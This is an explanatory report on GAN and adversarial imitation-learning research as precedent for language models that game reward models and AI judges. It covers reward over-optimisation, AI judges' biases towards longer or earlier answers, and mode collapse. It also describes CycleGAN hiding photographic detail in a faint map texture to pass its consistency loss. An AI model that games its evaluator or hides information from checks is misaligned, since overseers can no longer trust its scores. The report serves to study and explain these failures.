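# GANs and adversarial imitation learning as precedents for policies that game reward models and AI judges

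## How generators, discriminators and reward models are trained

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns random noise into outputs such as images. The discriminator receives a mixture of real and generated examples and estimates the probability that each one is real. Training adjusts the generator to raise this estimate for its outputs, and the estimate is its only training signal. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method and compared the two networks to counterfeiters and police.

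In 2016, adversarial imitation learning applied the same game to behaviour, with a simulated robot in place of the image generator and recordings of an expert in place of the photographs. Developers of large language models use a related process. They train a reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer, then train the language model to score well with it. Some instead use an AI judge, a language model that grades the answers. In this report, "evaluator" means any learned model whose score trains another model.

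A generator can score well with its evaluator without matching the target, and an evaluator can reject outputs that do match it. GAN researchers have encountered both failures for more than a decade, so their work is an obvious place to look for precedents when a language model games a reward model or an AI judge. How well a precedent applies depends heavily on whether the evaluator keeps learning from the generator's latest outputs or is frozen while the generator trains against it.

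### The GAN game

Write p(x) for the probability of an output x in the target data, q(x) for the probability that the generator produces it, and D(x) for the discriminator's estimate that x is real. Goodfellow and colleagues defined the game by a single quantity:

V = E_data[log D(x)] + E_gen[log(1 − D(x))]

E_data is an average over real examples and E_gen is an average over generated ones. Discriminator training raises V, and generator training lowers it. In each round, the training program draws a batch of real examples and a batch of generated ones, updates the discriminator once or a few times, then draws fresh noise and updates the generator once.

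What is the best discriminator against a given generator? The answer comes one output at a time. The contribution of x to V is p log D + q log(1 − D), which is greatest when

D*(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

The log-odds of this optimal discriminator simplify to log(D*/(1 − D*)) = log(p/q). The fraction p/q is the density ratio, the target's probability of an output divided by the generator's. A well-trained discriminator therefore estimates this ratio. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) points out that it does so without explicit access to either density.

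A discriminator's score therefore reflects how common a sample is in the data relative to the generator's current output, not the sample's quality. A flawless picture of a cat scores below one half if the generator makes such pictures more often than they occur in the data.

When q equals p, the optimal score is one half everywhere. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that q = p is the game's only solution. Substituting D* for D turns V into −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between p and q, which is zero only when the two distributions are equal. Their proof that training converges to this solution assumes that the discriminator is at its optimum after every step and that updates change q directly. In practice, updates change network weights, so the proof does not apply.

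The game as stated also gives the generator almost no signal early in training, when it has most to learn. Its samples are poor at that stage, and D is close to zero for all of them. The slope of log(1 − D) with respect to the discriminator's log-odds is −D, so it is close to zero too. Goodfellow and colleagues recommended maximising log D for the generated samples instead. The slope of log D is 1 − D, which is close to one for the same samples. Most later work calls this the non-saturating loss.

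### Policies, rewards and the policy gradient

Pixels vary continuously, so the training program can calculate how a small change to each pixel would alter the discriminator's score and pass that gradient back to the image generator. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) describes this as a strange kind of reinforcement learning in which the generator has access to the gradient of its reward and the reward function changes as the discriminator learns. Text gives no such gradient because a word can't be altered slightly, so language models need a training method that uses only the score.

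Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a policy, which assigns each situation a probability distribution over actions. Training raises the average reward, a number that measures how well the actions turned out. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual set-up for language models, in which the situation is a prompt x, the action is a whole completion y, and the policy receives one reward at the end. The policy corresponds to the generator in a GAN. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) stresses that text generation has no built-in equivalent of winning a game, so developers have to construct a reward from data.

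Given some reward, a policy-gradient algorithm samples a completion, scores it, and changes the policy's parameters θ in proportion to

Ψ · ∇ log π(y | x)

Here π(y | x) is the policy's probability of producing y. The gradient points in the direction that makes y more likely, and Ψ is a score for how good y was, often relative to the policy's average. The update makes y more likely when Ψ is positive and less likely when Ψ is negative. Because the evaluator affects the update only through Ψ, a high score has the same effect whether the completion deserved it or the evaluator made a mistake. The update also applies only to completions that the policy samples.

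### Reward models and AI judges

To build a reward model, developers show people two outputs and ask which is better. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, who brought the approach to deep reinforcement learning with video clips one to two seconds long, chose comparisons because people gave them more consistently than absolute scores. The Bradley–Terry model turns comparisons into a scale. It gives every completion a score r and sets

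P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Reward model training minimises −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)). If the chosen answer scores two points above the rejected one, the model assigns that choice a probability of 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores two points below, the loss is 2.13. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding a hundred to every score doesn't change it, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises against reading a raw score as an absolute utility.

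The same book describes this training as logistic regression on reward differences. A discriminator is also a logistic classifier, so the two evaluators are mathematically similar. But a discriminator's labels require no human work, because the training program tracks which samples came from the data set, and it can label the generator's newest outputs at every step. A reward model learns from human comparisons, which took the contractors hired by Christiano and colleagues three to five seconds each, and a policy may need far more scores than people could provide at that rate. Developers therefore have a reason to collect comparisons once, fit the reward model and freeze it. In the basic recipe that Lambert describes, reward-model training finishes before reinforcement learning starts.

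AI judges make labels cheap again. A developer gives a language model grading instructions, a question and two answers, and asks which answer is better. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that every judge it tested was sensitive to the order of the answers, and that padding an answer with a repetitive list could win the comparison. Newer judges do better. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), an audit of 21 judges, the bias towards long answers was at most about 0.01, and chance-corrected agreement rose from 0.309 for GPT-4o to 0.606 for GPT-5.4. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found more mixed results when it paired answers with expanded versions of themselves. Several models favoured the longer text, by 0.24 to 0.44, while Claude slightly favoured the shorter. These audits test judges on a fixed set of answers, but a policy that trains against one judge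 produces its own answers, and a bias too small to matter on a benchmark may still be large enough to reward thousands of updates in the same direction.

The usual guard against this is a KL penalty. In place of the average reward alone, training maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The reference model π_ref is normally the policy before reinforcement learning. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's own outputs, and β sets how strongly the objective penalises it. Under this objective, the best policy π(y | x) is exactly proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Each completion's original probability is weighted by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and a larger β makes that factor grow more slowly. The penalty limits how far the policy moves from π_ref, whether towards better answers or towards the evaluator's errors.

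### When a discriminator contains a reward

In inverse reinforcement learning, the discriminator and the reward model can be the same object. This method infers the reward, or its negative, the cost, that would explain an expert's demonstrations. Its maximum-entropy version assumes that the expert produces a trajectory τ (a full sequence of situations and actions) with probability exp(−c(τ))/Z, where c is the unknown cost and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) builds this assumption into a discriminator of the form p/(p + q), where p is exp(−c(τ))/Z and q is the policy's density. Since q is known, only c and Z have to be learned. The paper proves that the value of Z that minimises the discriminator's loss is a standard sampling estimate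 of the true constant. With Z at that value, the discriminator's gradient with respect to the cost is identical to that of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The paper also proves that the generator's loss, the negative of the discriminator's log-odds, equals the expected cost minus the policy's entropy, up to a constant. Training this GAN is therefore equivalent to inferring a reward and optimising a policy for it, with a bonus for variety.

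Finn and colleagues also expected the special structure to make training more stable, because the best cost function depends only on the expert's distribution and doesn't have to change with the policy. Optimising over whole trajectories proved noisy, though, and *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor that works on single pairs of situation and action. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), the best-known method of the family, uses an ordinary discriminator, from which the cost can't be recovered.

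The equivalence only partly covers language models trained on human preferences. A language model meets the technical condition because it can compute the probability of its own outputs. But the theorem concerns an evaluator that learns from demonstrations and trains alongside the policy. A reward model that is fitted to comparisons and then frozen does neither, so a precedent from GANs applies to it only if the precedent still holds without those two features.

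### The same data with a frozen and a co-trained evaluator

For example, suppose half the data are of type A and half of type B, and the generator currently makes 90% A and 10% B. The optimal discriminator gives A a score of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9) = 0.357 and B a score of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1) = 0.833. B scores higher because the generator makes too little of it, not because it is better than A.

| Generator's output | Average score, discriminator frozen at the start | Score of A after retraining | Score of B after retraining |
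|---|---|---|---|
| 90% A, 10% B | 0.405 | 0.357 | 0.833 |
| 60% A, 40% B | 0.548 | 0.455 | 0.556 |
| 50% A, 50% B | 0.595 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 30% A, 70% B | 0.690 | 0.625 | 0.417 |
| 0% A, 100% B | 0.833 | 1.000 | 0.333 |

If the discriminator is frozen, every step from A to B raises the average score. *Solving Min-Max Optimization with Hidden Structure via Gradient Descent Ascent* (2021) explains why this happens in general. Against a fixed discriminator, the objective is linear in the generator's distribution, so putting all the probability on the best-scoring output is always optimal. The generator passes through the correct mixture at a score of 0.595 and continues to 0.833, by which point it has dropped half the data. It then has 50% of its probability in the wrong place, up from 40% at the start. This is both mode collapse, the loss of whole kinds of output, and over-optimisation,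 in which the evaluator's score keeps rising after true quality has begun to fall. Goodfellow and colleagues warned in 2014 against training a generator too long without updating the discriminator for this reason.

If the discriminator is retrained along the way, B's advantage shrinks, disappears at the correct mixture, and reverses when the generator overshoots. This pushes the generator toward the correct mixture but doesn't guarantee that it settles there. Large steps can carry it back and forth past that point, and the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* reports that GANs often oscillate between kinds of sample. The last row of the table shows a different problem. The retrained discriminator would give A a perfect score, but a policy that learns only from its own samples and no longer produces any A never receives that score.

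A KL penalty can correct the frozen case exactly if the reward is the frozen discriminator's log-odds, log(p/q), and the reference model is the starting generator. With β = 1, the best policy is q multiplied by p/q, which is p, half A and half B. With β = 0.5 it overshoots to 90% B, and with β = 2 it stops at 25% B. The value β = 1 is right only because the score is an exact density ratio measured against the reference model. Scores from human preferences have no such relation to the policy's starting point, so the right penalty cannot be derived mathematically in advance.

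### Scores that are too high and scores that are too low

The discriminator in the toy case was perfect when it was frozen. Real evaluators also make mistakes, and the effect on the generator depends on the direction of the mistake.

Some reward models score bad outputs too high. Lambert's examples from language models are long, confident answers that are no more helpful, and repetitions of rare tokens that happen to raise the score through quirks of the reward model's training. He distinguishes exploiting these errors from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. A policy that exploits them does earn higher scores on new prompts as well as old ones, but the score was the wrong target.

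Some discriminators score good outputs too low. A discriminator may separate real from generated samples by details it has memorised from the training images (discriminator overfitting) or by a spurious feature, such as the lighting in an expert's videos. The generator can then improve at the task without scoring higher. In *Stabilizing Generative Adversarial Networks*, Wiatrak, Albrecht and Nystrom (2019) describe the extreme case, in which the discriminator outputs one for every real sample and zero for every generated one, and its gradient almost disappears. They write that the non-saturating loss eases this problem but causes more oscillation.

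If a frozen evaluator rewards a flaw in the policy's output, it will keep rewarding that flaw for as long as the policy produces it. A co-trained discriminator can learn to penalise the flaw, but each update may also lead it to rely on a new difference between real and generated samples, whether or not that difference matters.

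## Image GANs that leave out part of the data, and language models that lose variety

In the two-type example above, the generator left out half the data because its discriminator was frozen. Image GANs lose variety even though their discriminators keep learning. A GAN trained on handwritten digits may produce convincing ones and sevens and almost nothing else. This is called mode collapse. Each digit is a mode, or peak, in the data's probability distribution. Many writers now also use the term for language models that give nearly the same answer every time after reward training. If the two problems have different causes, remedies for one may not work for the other.

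### How a generator collapses and then cycles

Suppose the generator makes all ten digits and its sevens score best. The discriminator looks at one image at a time, so a seven's score doesn't depend on how many other sevens are in the batch. Each update moves every sample in the direction that raises its own score, and many threes and nines drift towards sevens. The discriminator soon receives far more generated sevens than real sevens and lowers their score. By then the samples are nearly identical, so they receive nearly identical gradients and move together, perhaps to ones. The discriminator then learns to reject ones. Its score for sevens rises again because it now receives few generated sevens, and the generator can go back to making them.

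Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016) gave this account in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*. The generator can keep leaving out digits even though a good discriminator scores them very highly, because the generator learns only from the slope of the score at the images it already makes. A high score for a distant kind of image does not change that slope.

*Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (Metz, Poole and colleagues, 2016) shows the cycle using points in a plane, drawn from eight narrow Gaussian clusters in a ring. A standard GAN put nearly all its probability on one cluster, moved to another when the discriminator learned to reject those samples, and kept moving round the ring without settling. Wiatrak and colleagues report a stronger claim from the same work, that every generator update is a partial collapse. The reason is that a generator update treats the discriminator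 as fixed. A co-trained evaluator is therefore frozen during each generator step and has to correct the resulting collapse afterwards.

Unrolling addresses this by including the discriminator's response in the generator's loss. Before each generator update, the training program calculates how the discriminator would change over its next K updates, and computes the generator's gradient through those changes. The generator minimises V(G, D_K(G)) instead of V(G, D), where D_K(G) is the discriminator after those K updates. Crowding onto one cluster now gives the generator a higher loss. With ten unrolled steps, the generator spread over all eight clusters and stayed there.

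Metz and colleagues also tried a harder test. They stacked three random digits in the colour channels of each image, which gives 1,000 possible combinations, or modes, and counted how many the generator produced. They deliberately used small discriminators.

| Unrolled steps | Combinations produced, discriminator a quarter of the generator's size | Combinations produced, discriminator half the generator's size |
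|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 628 |
| 1 | 65 | 524 |
| 5 | 236 | 732 |
| 10 | 327 | 817 |

Unrolling helped with both discriminator sizes, though a single step made results slightly worse with the larger one. Doubling the discriminator's size helped more than ten steps of unrolling did. Google's guide for developers still lists unrolling among the remedies for mode collapse, but each step adds computation. Unrolling also doesn't help against a frozen reward model, because it works by anticipating the discriminator's updates and a frozen model doesn't update.

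Other evidence also points to the training procedure as the cause. Lecture notes from MIT describe an analysis by Li, Mądry, Peebles and Schmidt of GANs that learn simple Gaussian distributions. In their model, training converges if the discriminator is optimal at every step, but can collapse if the discriminator takes ordinary gradient steps. In *Empirical Analysis of Overfitting and Mode Drop in GAN Training*, Yazici, Foo and colleagues (2020) removed the randomness from training and found almost no missing modes, but their GANs overfitted. Covering the modes is less impressive when the generator does it by memorising the training set, but the result is still evidence against the GAN objective being the main cause.

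### What a discriminator of limited size cannot detect

The objective is not entirely innocent, however. The proof that q = p is the only solution assumes a discriminator that can represent any function. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets*, asked what happens when it has only p adjustable parameters (a count, unrelated to the distribution p(x)). They proved that a generator can then come within ε of the best possible value of the objective while producing only about

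m = C · p · log(p/ε) / ε²

different outputs. C is a constant, and the full bound also has terms for the range of the scores and for how fast they change with the parameters.

The proof is a counting argument. Suppose the generator produces only m random examples from the target. For any one discriminator, the chance that its average score on these examples differs from its average over the whole target by more than ε shrinks exponentially in mε². A discriminator with p parameters has only about exp(p log(p/ε)) distinguishable behaviors. Once m is large enough that this number times the chance for each one is small, then with high probability no setting of the parameters gives a gap larger than ε. More real data or more training would not help, because the theorem covers every setting.

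For a million parameters, ε = 0.1 and C = 1, the bound comes to about 1.6 billion images, about a thousand times the size of ImageNet, the standard collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs. In practice, a generator with that much variety would satisfy most users. The theorem also proves only that a low-variety solution exists, not that training finds one.

*Do GANs Actually Learn the Distribution?* (Arora and Zhang, 2017) uses the birthday paradox to test how varied a GAN's images are. In a room of 23 people, two probably share a birthday, even though there are 365 possible birthdays. Similarly, if a generator produces N distinct images equally often, the chance of a duplicate among s samples is about 1 − exp(−s²/2N), which passes one half when s is about 1.2√N. Arora and Zhang drew a batch of images, had a program pick out the most similar pairs, and checked those pairs by eye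 for duplicates.

When a standard convolutional GAN was trained on about 200,000 celebrity photographs, batches of about 400 generated faces contained a duplicate at least half the time. Arora and Zhang squared the batch size and estimated that the GAN could produce 160,000 distinct faces. (The formula above gives about 115,000.) Another design, which also trains an encoder from images back to noise, needed batches of about 1,000 to produce duplicates that often, which suggests about a million distinct faces. The duplicates did not match any training photograph, so the generators were not simply copying. Variety also increased with the size of the discriminator, as the theorem would suggest.

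The estimate is rough, because a generator that makes a few faces far too often and millions of others rarely would also fail the test. Even so, the test detected a lack of variety that nobody would notice by looking at a page of samples, and it works on any model one can sample repeatedly.

### Judging samples in groups, and training at scale

Salimans and colleagues attributed collapse to the discriminator processing each sample separately, so they proposed minibatch discrimination, which lets it compare samples. The discriminator computes a set of features for each image, measures how close they are to the features of every other image in the batch, and uses the sum of these similarities as extra information when scoring the image. It still gives each image its own score, but it can now give a seven a lower score because the batch is full of sevens. The gradient then pushes the generator's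 samples apart.

*PacGAN* (2017) simplified the idea by giving the discriminator two or more samples at once, all real or all generated, and having it classify them as a group. This penalizes a generator that drops modes more than one that only gets the proportions wrong, as a small calculation shows. Suppose one generator never produces a fifth of the data and makes the rest 1.25 times too often. Another covers everything but makes one half of the data at 0.6 times the right rate and the other half at 1.4 times. With one sample, the best possible discriminator is right 60% of the time against either generator. With two, it is right 68% of the time against the first generator but only 62% of the time against the second.

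Batches also mattered in BigGAN, the largest GAN experiment of its time, which Brock, Donahue and Simonyan presented in 2018. Its generator was trained on ImageNet and receives the category of the image it should make. Raising the batch size from 256 images to 2,048 improved its Inception Score, a measure of how recognisable and varied the images are, by 46%. Brock and colleagues conjectured that a larger batch covers more modes and so gives both networks better gradients. Training also became less stable, and image quality eventually broke down, so they kept the version from just before the breakdown. They called this breakdown "collapse", a word also used for the loss of variety, which has caused some confusion. A model can break down without first losing variety, and it can train smoothly for weeks while leaving out part of the data.

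Scale clearly helps with the breakdown. *GAN Discriminators Don’t Generalize?* quotes the BigGAN paper's finding that models trained on JFT-300M, Google's internal collection of some 300 million images, remained stable over many hundreds of thousands of iterations. In *GANs Didn’t Fail, They Were Abandoned*, the independent researcher Gwern Branwen bases his argument on this result. He adds that Tensorfork, an informal group he belonged to, trained BigGAN on a mixture of about 110 million images without the instability that everyone had warned of. A software bug limited the quality of the generated images, but training still ran smoothly.

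None of this measures coverage. Branwen lists a bias towards precision over recall among the advantages of GANs, meaning that they produce good samples from most of the distribution rather than weaker samples from nearly all of it. That may be the right choice for most uses, as he says, but it means that part of the distribution is missing. In *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, Ravuri and Vinyals (2019) measured the loss by training an image classifier entirely on pictures from a later version of BigGAN and testing it on real photographs. It was right 43% of the time, against 73% for a classifier trained on real pictures. Some of the shortfall must come from flaws in the images, but a classifier trained on pictures from another type of model did better, even though that model had worse scores for realism. BigGAN also receives a category label with each request,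 which a language model doesn't, so it can lose variety within a category but cannot drop a whole one.

BigGAN's users often reduced variety further on purpose. *Large scale GAN training for high fidelity natural image synthesis* (2019) describes the truncation trick, which redraws any component of the input noise that falls beyond a cutoff. The generator then receives only the kind of noise that was most common in training, and its images get better but more alike. The user can restore the variety by raising the cutoff, since the network has not changed.

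The most complete recovery of modes on a standard test comes from a change to the loss. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (2025), Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues presented R3GAN, a deliberately plain modern design. Its discriminator learns from pairs, one real sample x and one generated sample x′, by minimising

−log σ(D(x) − D(x′))

This is the Bradley–Terry loss for a reward model, with the real sample as the chosen answer and the generated one as the rejected answer. A GAN with the original loss and two gradient penalties, which limit how steeply the discriminator's score can change, covered 693 of the 1,000 digit combinations. With the paired loss and the same penalties, it covered all 1,000. Sun, Fang and Schwing (2020) gave a theoretical reason for this improvement in *Towards a Better Global Loss Landscape of GANs*. They proved for a simplified setting that the original loss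 has exponentially many bad basins, where the generator is stuck with modes missing, and that the paired loss has none.

R3GAN shows that learning from a discriminator does not inevitably cause mode collapse. It does not settle the question, because a thousand equally common combinations of digits are much easier to cover than the world's photographs. R3GAN's discriminator also only partly resembles a frozen reward model, since it is trained alongside its generator.

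### Why reward-trained language models repeat themselves

People began applying the term "mode collapse" to language models after *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous writer janus. One of OpenAI's models gave strangely confident and repetitive answers to open questions, and janus blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward-model training described earlier. It later emerged that OpenAI had instead fine-tuned the model on examples of good answers, which can narrow a model's output even when there is no evaluator to game.

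Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) separated the effects of the two training stages in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They took models that had learned only from examples, trained some of them further against a reward model, and sampled many answers to each prompt. The reward-trained models did better on unfamiliar kinds of prompt, but their answers were much less varied in wording and meaning. The models were small by today's standards, but people still complain about the loss of variety. *Generative AI mode collapse*, also by Branwen, describes models that will not write a poem without rhymes, and compares the effect to mode collapse in other generative models.

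The mathematics suggests a different cause. For two answers to one prompt, the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty with weight β becomes

π(y₁)/π(y₂) = π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂) · exp((r₁ − r₂)/β)

Suppose the reference model gives the two answers equally often, the first scores 0.1 higher, and β is 0.05. The best policy then gives the first answer exp(2), or about 7.4, times as often as the second, a split of 88% to 12%. With β = 0.2, the split is 62% to 38%. With β = 0.01, the policy gives the first answer about 22,000 times as often as the second.

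In the Bradley–Terry model, a reward gap of 0.1 means that people choose the first answer 52.5% of the time. Training turns this nearly even split into 88 to 12, even though the reward model is correct here and the policy hasn't exploited any error in it. The 88 to 12 split is the optimum of the training objective, whereas a GAN that has lost half its modes is far from the optimum of its own objective.

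GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) draw this conclusion in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. They show that the optimum can be varied or narrow with either direction of the KL divergence. The result depends mostly on the size of β and on how differences in reward compare with differences in reference probability, and the settings in common use make the optimum narrow. Many researchers had blamed the direction of the divergence, because the usual penalty averages over the policy's own outputs, and in other settings that form tends to select one mode while the opposite direction tends to cover them all.

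Equal rewards do not solve the problem. If two answers are both correct and both score 1, but the reference model gives the first ten times as often, the best policy keeps that ten-to-one ratio for every value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues therefore add a bonus to the reward for rarer answers, among those that are good enough, equal to β times the logarithm of how much rarer they are. With β = 0.05, the rarer answer gets an extra 0.115, and the best policy gives both answers equally often. This improved both quality and variety in their experiments on language models and on models that propose molecules.

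Human preferences can reduce variety further. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, found that people tend to prefer the more typical of two answers even when both are equally correct. If the learned reward includes a term α · log π_ref for typicality, the best policy raises the reference probability to the power 1 + α/β. When α equals β, a ten-to-one ratio of probabilities becomes a hundred to one. This could count as an evaluator error if the developers did not mean to reward typicality, though the reward model would accurately reflect its raters' preferences. Zhang and colleagues also found that much of the variety can be recovered. Asking a model for several answers with their probabilities, instead of one answer, made its creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied.

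Variety can shrink even without a learned evaluator. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) studied models trained on problems with answers that a program can check, so there was no reward model to game. The trained models solved more problems than the original models when each had one attempt per problem, but the original models solved more with many attempts, because their attempts differed more.

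So the two phenomena look alike but mostly have different causes. In both, an evaluator that scores one output at a time cannot detect repetition. An AI judge, however capable, may give the same joke full marks a thousand times. The remedy from GANs also applies here. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sample a group of answers to each prompt and multiply each answer's quality score by a measure of how many others in the group differ from it in meaning. This is close to minibatch discrimination, with a trained classifier deciding which answers mean the same thing. Because the classifier is itself a learned evaluator, a policy may find ways to satisfy it with answers that differ only superficially.

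### A dispute over what GANs teach

Several AI researchers argued about this precedent on LessWrong in late 2022, in the comments on Barak and Edelman's essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. The essay argued that most of the benefit of AI will come from systems with short-term goals whose work people can assess. When the discussion turned to AI systems that check one another's work, Boaz Barak granted that systems trained jointly, as in a GAN, might settle into an undesirable equilibrium, but he said this problem was well understood.

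Another commenter argued that collapse among AI systems that check each other would work very differently from collapse in a GAN, and would depend on how people divided the tasks and how well they could judge one system's work with another's help. The commenter added that GANs themselves were not that well understood, and that if human survival depended on avoiding mode collapse in a GAN, current knowledge would not justify relaxing. Barak replied that he had meant only that the problem is well known, not that anyone knows how to solve it, which took back most of the reassurance in his first remark.

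Branwen doubted that a problem remained. He wanted evidence that scale does not solve it, and evidence against Brock's suggestion that GANs drop modes because their batches contain too little variety. The results on JFT-300M support him on stability. On coverage, Ravuri and Vinyals's classifier experiment provides at least some of the evidence he wanted, but it used a model trained on ImageNet, so it does not show whether training on a much larger data set would fix the problem.

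Barak answered with the example of language models over-optimised against a model of human ratings. He explained that, in general, a learned metric may be accurate on ordinary outputs, but maximising it leads to extreme outputs, where its errors are. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) had measured this effect, and one of its authors then questioned the comparison. The reward model in those experiments had learned only from the original policy's samples, while a GAN's discriminator constantly receives new ones. The author expected repeated retraining to reduce over-optimisation, and said GAN mode collapse seemed largely unrelated to it.

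The author's distinction holds up well, and it applies to the essay's own proposal. *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* accepts in a footnote that an AI may over-optimise the tests it trains on, and suggests that regularisation can probably deal with this. The standard regulariser for language models is the KL penalty. A larger β preserves more variety, but it limits real improvements as well as the exploitation of errors. Retraining the evaluator, the remedy drawn from GANs, does not remove the loss of variety. In the example with a gap of 0.1, a reward model retrained on unlimited fresh comparisons would learn the same gap, and the best policy would still give the first answer 88% of the time.

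## Image generators that pass the discriminator with hidden signals and artefacts

Mode collapse becomes apparent only across many samples, but CycleGAN and StyleGAN had flaws in nearly every image they made. CycleGAN's images carried a faint hidden signal, and StyleGAN's contained a blob. Both flaws lasted to the end of training even though the discriminators kept learning.

### Photographs hidden inside maps

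CycleGAN translates images from one style to another, such as aerial photographs into street maps. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for cases where no matching pairs are available, so it trains on a set of photographs and a set of maps without information about which map shows which place.

The system has two generators, or translators. F turns a photograph x into a map F(x), and G turns a map y into a photograph G(y). One discriminator compares F's maps with real maps, and another compares G's photographs with real photographs. Neither can tell whether a map shows the same place as the photograph it came from, so a translator that always drew a perfect map of the wrong town would pass. Zhu and colleagues therefore added a cycle-consistency loss:

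‖G(F(x)) − x‖₁ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖₁

The cycle-consistency loss adds up the pixel differences between each image and its reconstruction after a round trip through both translators. It had ten times the weight of the discriminators' losses. The idea was that G could rebuild the photograph only if F had drawn the right streets and buildings.

In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. The photographs it reconstructed from its generated maps were nearly identical to the originals, which was suspicious. One photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The generated map showed the roof as solid grey, yet the reconstruction had every dot in the right place.

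A street map doesn't record roof colours or the positions of trees, so many different photographs correspond to the same map. A faithful translation must lose these details, but the cycle-consistency loss penalises losing them. When Chu and colleagues amplified the local contrast of a generated map, areas that had looked blank showed a fine texture that a real map lacked. A 256-by-256 colour image has 196,608 colour values, and shifting each by at most one level out of 256 could store up to 39 kilobytes in such a texture, more than a typical JPEG photograph of that size.

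Several tests confirmed that the texture carried the missing details. In one, the researchers added random noise to generated maps before passing them to G. Noise with a standard deviation of 3 levels out of 256 changed the reconstructions almost as much as stronger noise. Saving the map as a JPEG file, which discards fine detail, destroyed the reconstruction. Smooth noise, which shifts neighbouring pixels together, had little effect. G's reconstructions therefore depended mostly on faint differences between neighbouring pixels, not on the streets and buildings that a person would see.

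In another test, they edited a tree into a grass field at two spots and recorded how each edit changed the generated map. When they added both changes to the original map, G produced a photograph with both trees. Adding one of these changes to the map of another area did not reliably produce a tree, so the code depended partly on the rest of the image.

Chu and colleagues connected the hidden signal to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes chosen to make a network produce a badly wrong output. They adjusted the pixels of an arbitrary map y by gradient descent to minimise ‖G(y) − x*‖, where x* was an unrelated photograph. Changes too faint to see made G produce x* from almost any map. The cycle-consistency loss ‖G(F(x)) − x‖ has the same form, but training adjusts F instead of individual pixels. Training F therefore amounts to training it to make adversarial examples for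 G.

The translators gamed the cycle-consistency loss. The loss has a fixed formula, but it is computed from the output of G, which is a learned network. Like a co-trained discriminator, G keeps learning throughout training, but it is trained to lower the same loss as F. As training went on, smaller and smaller changes to a map were enough to control G's output, and Chu and colleagues describe G as cooperating in the attack. Co-training corrects a generator's errors only if the evaluator is trained to detect them.

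The map discriminator did have that objective, and it could in principle have learned to reject the texture, since the 70 by 70 pixel patches it scored were large enough to contain it. Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019), in *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, point out that the discriminator never receives a real and a generated version of the same content. It therefore has to detect a faint texture among the ordinary differences between one map and another. The weighting may also have contributed, because even if the discriminator lowered its score slightly, removing the texture would have raised the cycle-consistency loss, which had ten times the weight.

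Bashkirova and colleagues tried two remedies. The first adds noise to the map during training, before G receives it, to make a faint code unreliable. The second adds a third kind of discriminator, which receives a photograph and its reconstruction in random order and must pick out the reconstruction. To measure the hidden signal, they replaced every colour in a generated map with the nearest colour found in real maps and recorded how much the reconstruction error rose.

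| Training method | Rise in reconstruction error (lower means less hidden information) | Accuracy of the generated maps |
|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 21.8 | 23.3% |
| With noise | 12.3 | 24.2% |
| With the extra discriminator | 7.5 | 24.1% |

Both remedies removed much of the hidden signal but made the maps only slightly more accurate. A model trained on matching pairs reached 30.1%. The hidden signal explains how CycleGAN achieved such good reconstructions from poor maps, but it was not the main reason the maps were poor.

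### StyleGAN's droplets

StyleGAN is an image generator from Nvidia, best known for its realistic faces. Karras, Laine and colleagues reported in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (2019) that most of its images contained a blob resembling a water droplet. Even when the droplet wasn't visible in the finished image, it was present in the feature maps, the grids of numbers from which the generator builds the image. It first appeared at a resolution of about 64 by 64 and grew stronger at higher resolutions. The researchers were puzzled because a discriminator should be able to detect such a consistent artefact.

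They traced the droplet to a normalisation step that rescaled every feature map to a standard mean and variance, which erases information about how strong one feature is compared with another. The generator can get round this by creating a large spike in one place. Suppose a 64-by-64 feature map has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Changing one of its 4,096 values to 100 raises the standard deviation to about 1.86, and normalisation then shrinks all the other values by that factor. By varying the size of the spike, the generator can control the strength of the feature everywhere else.

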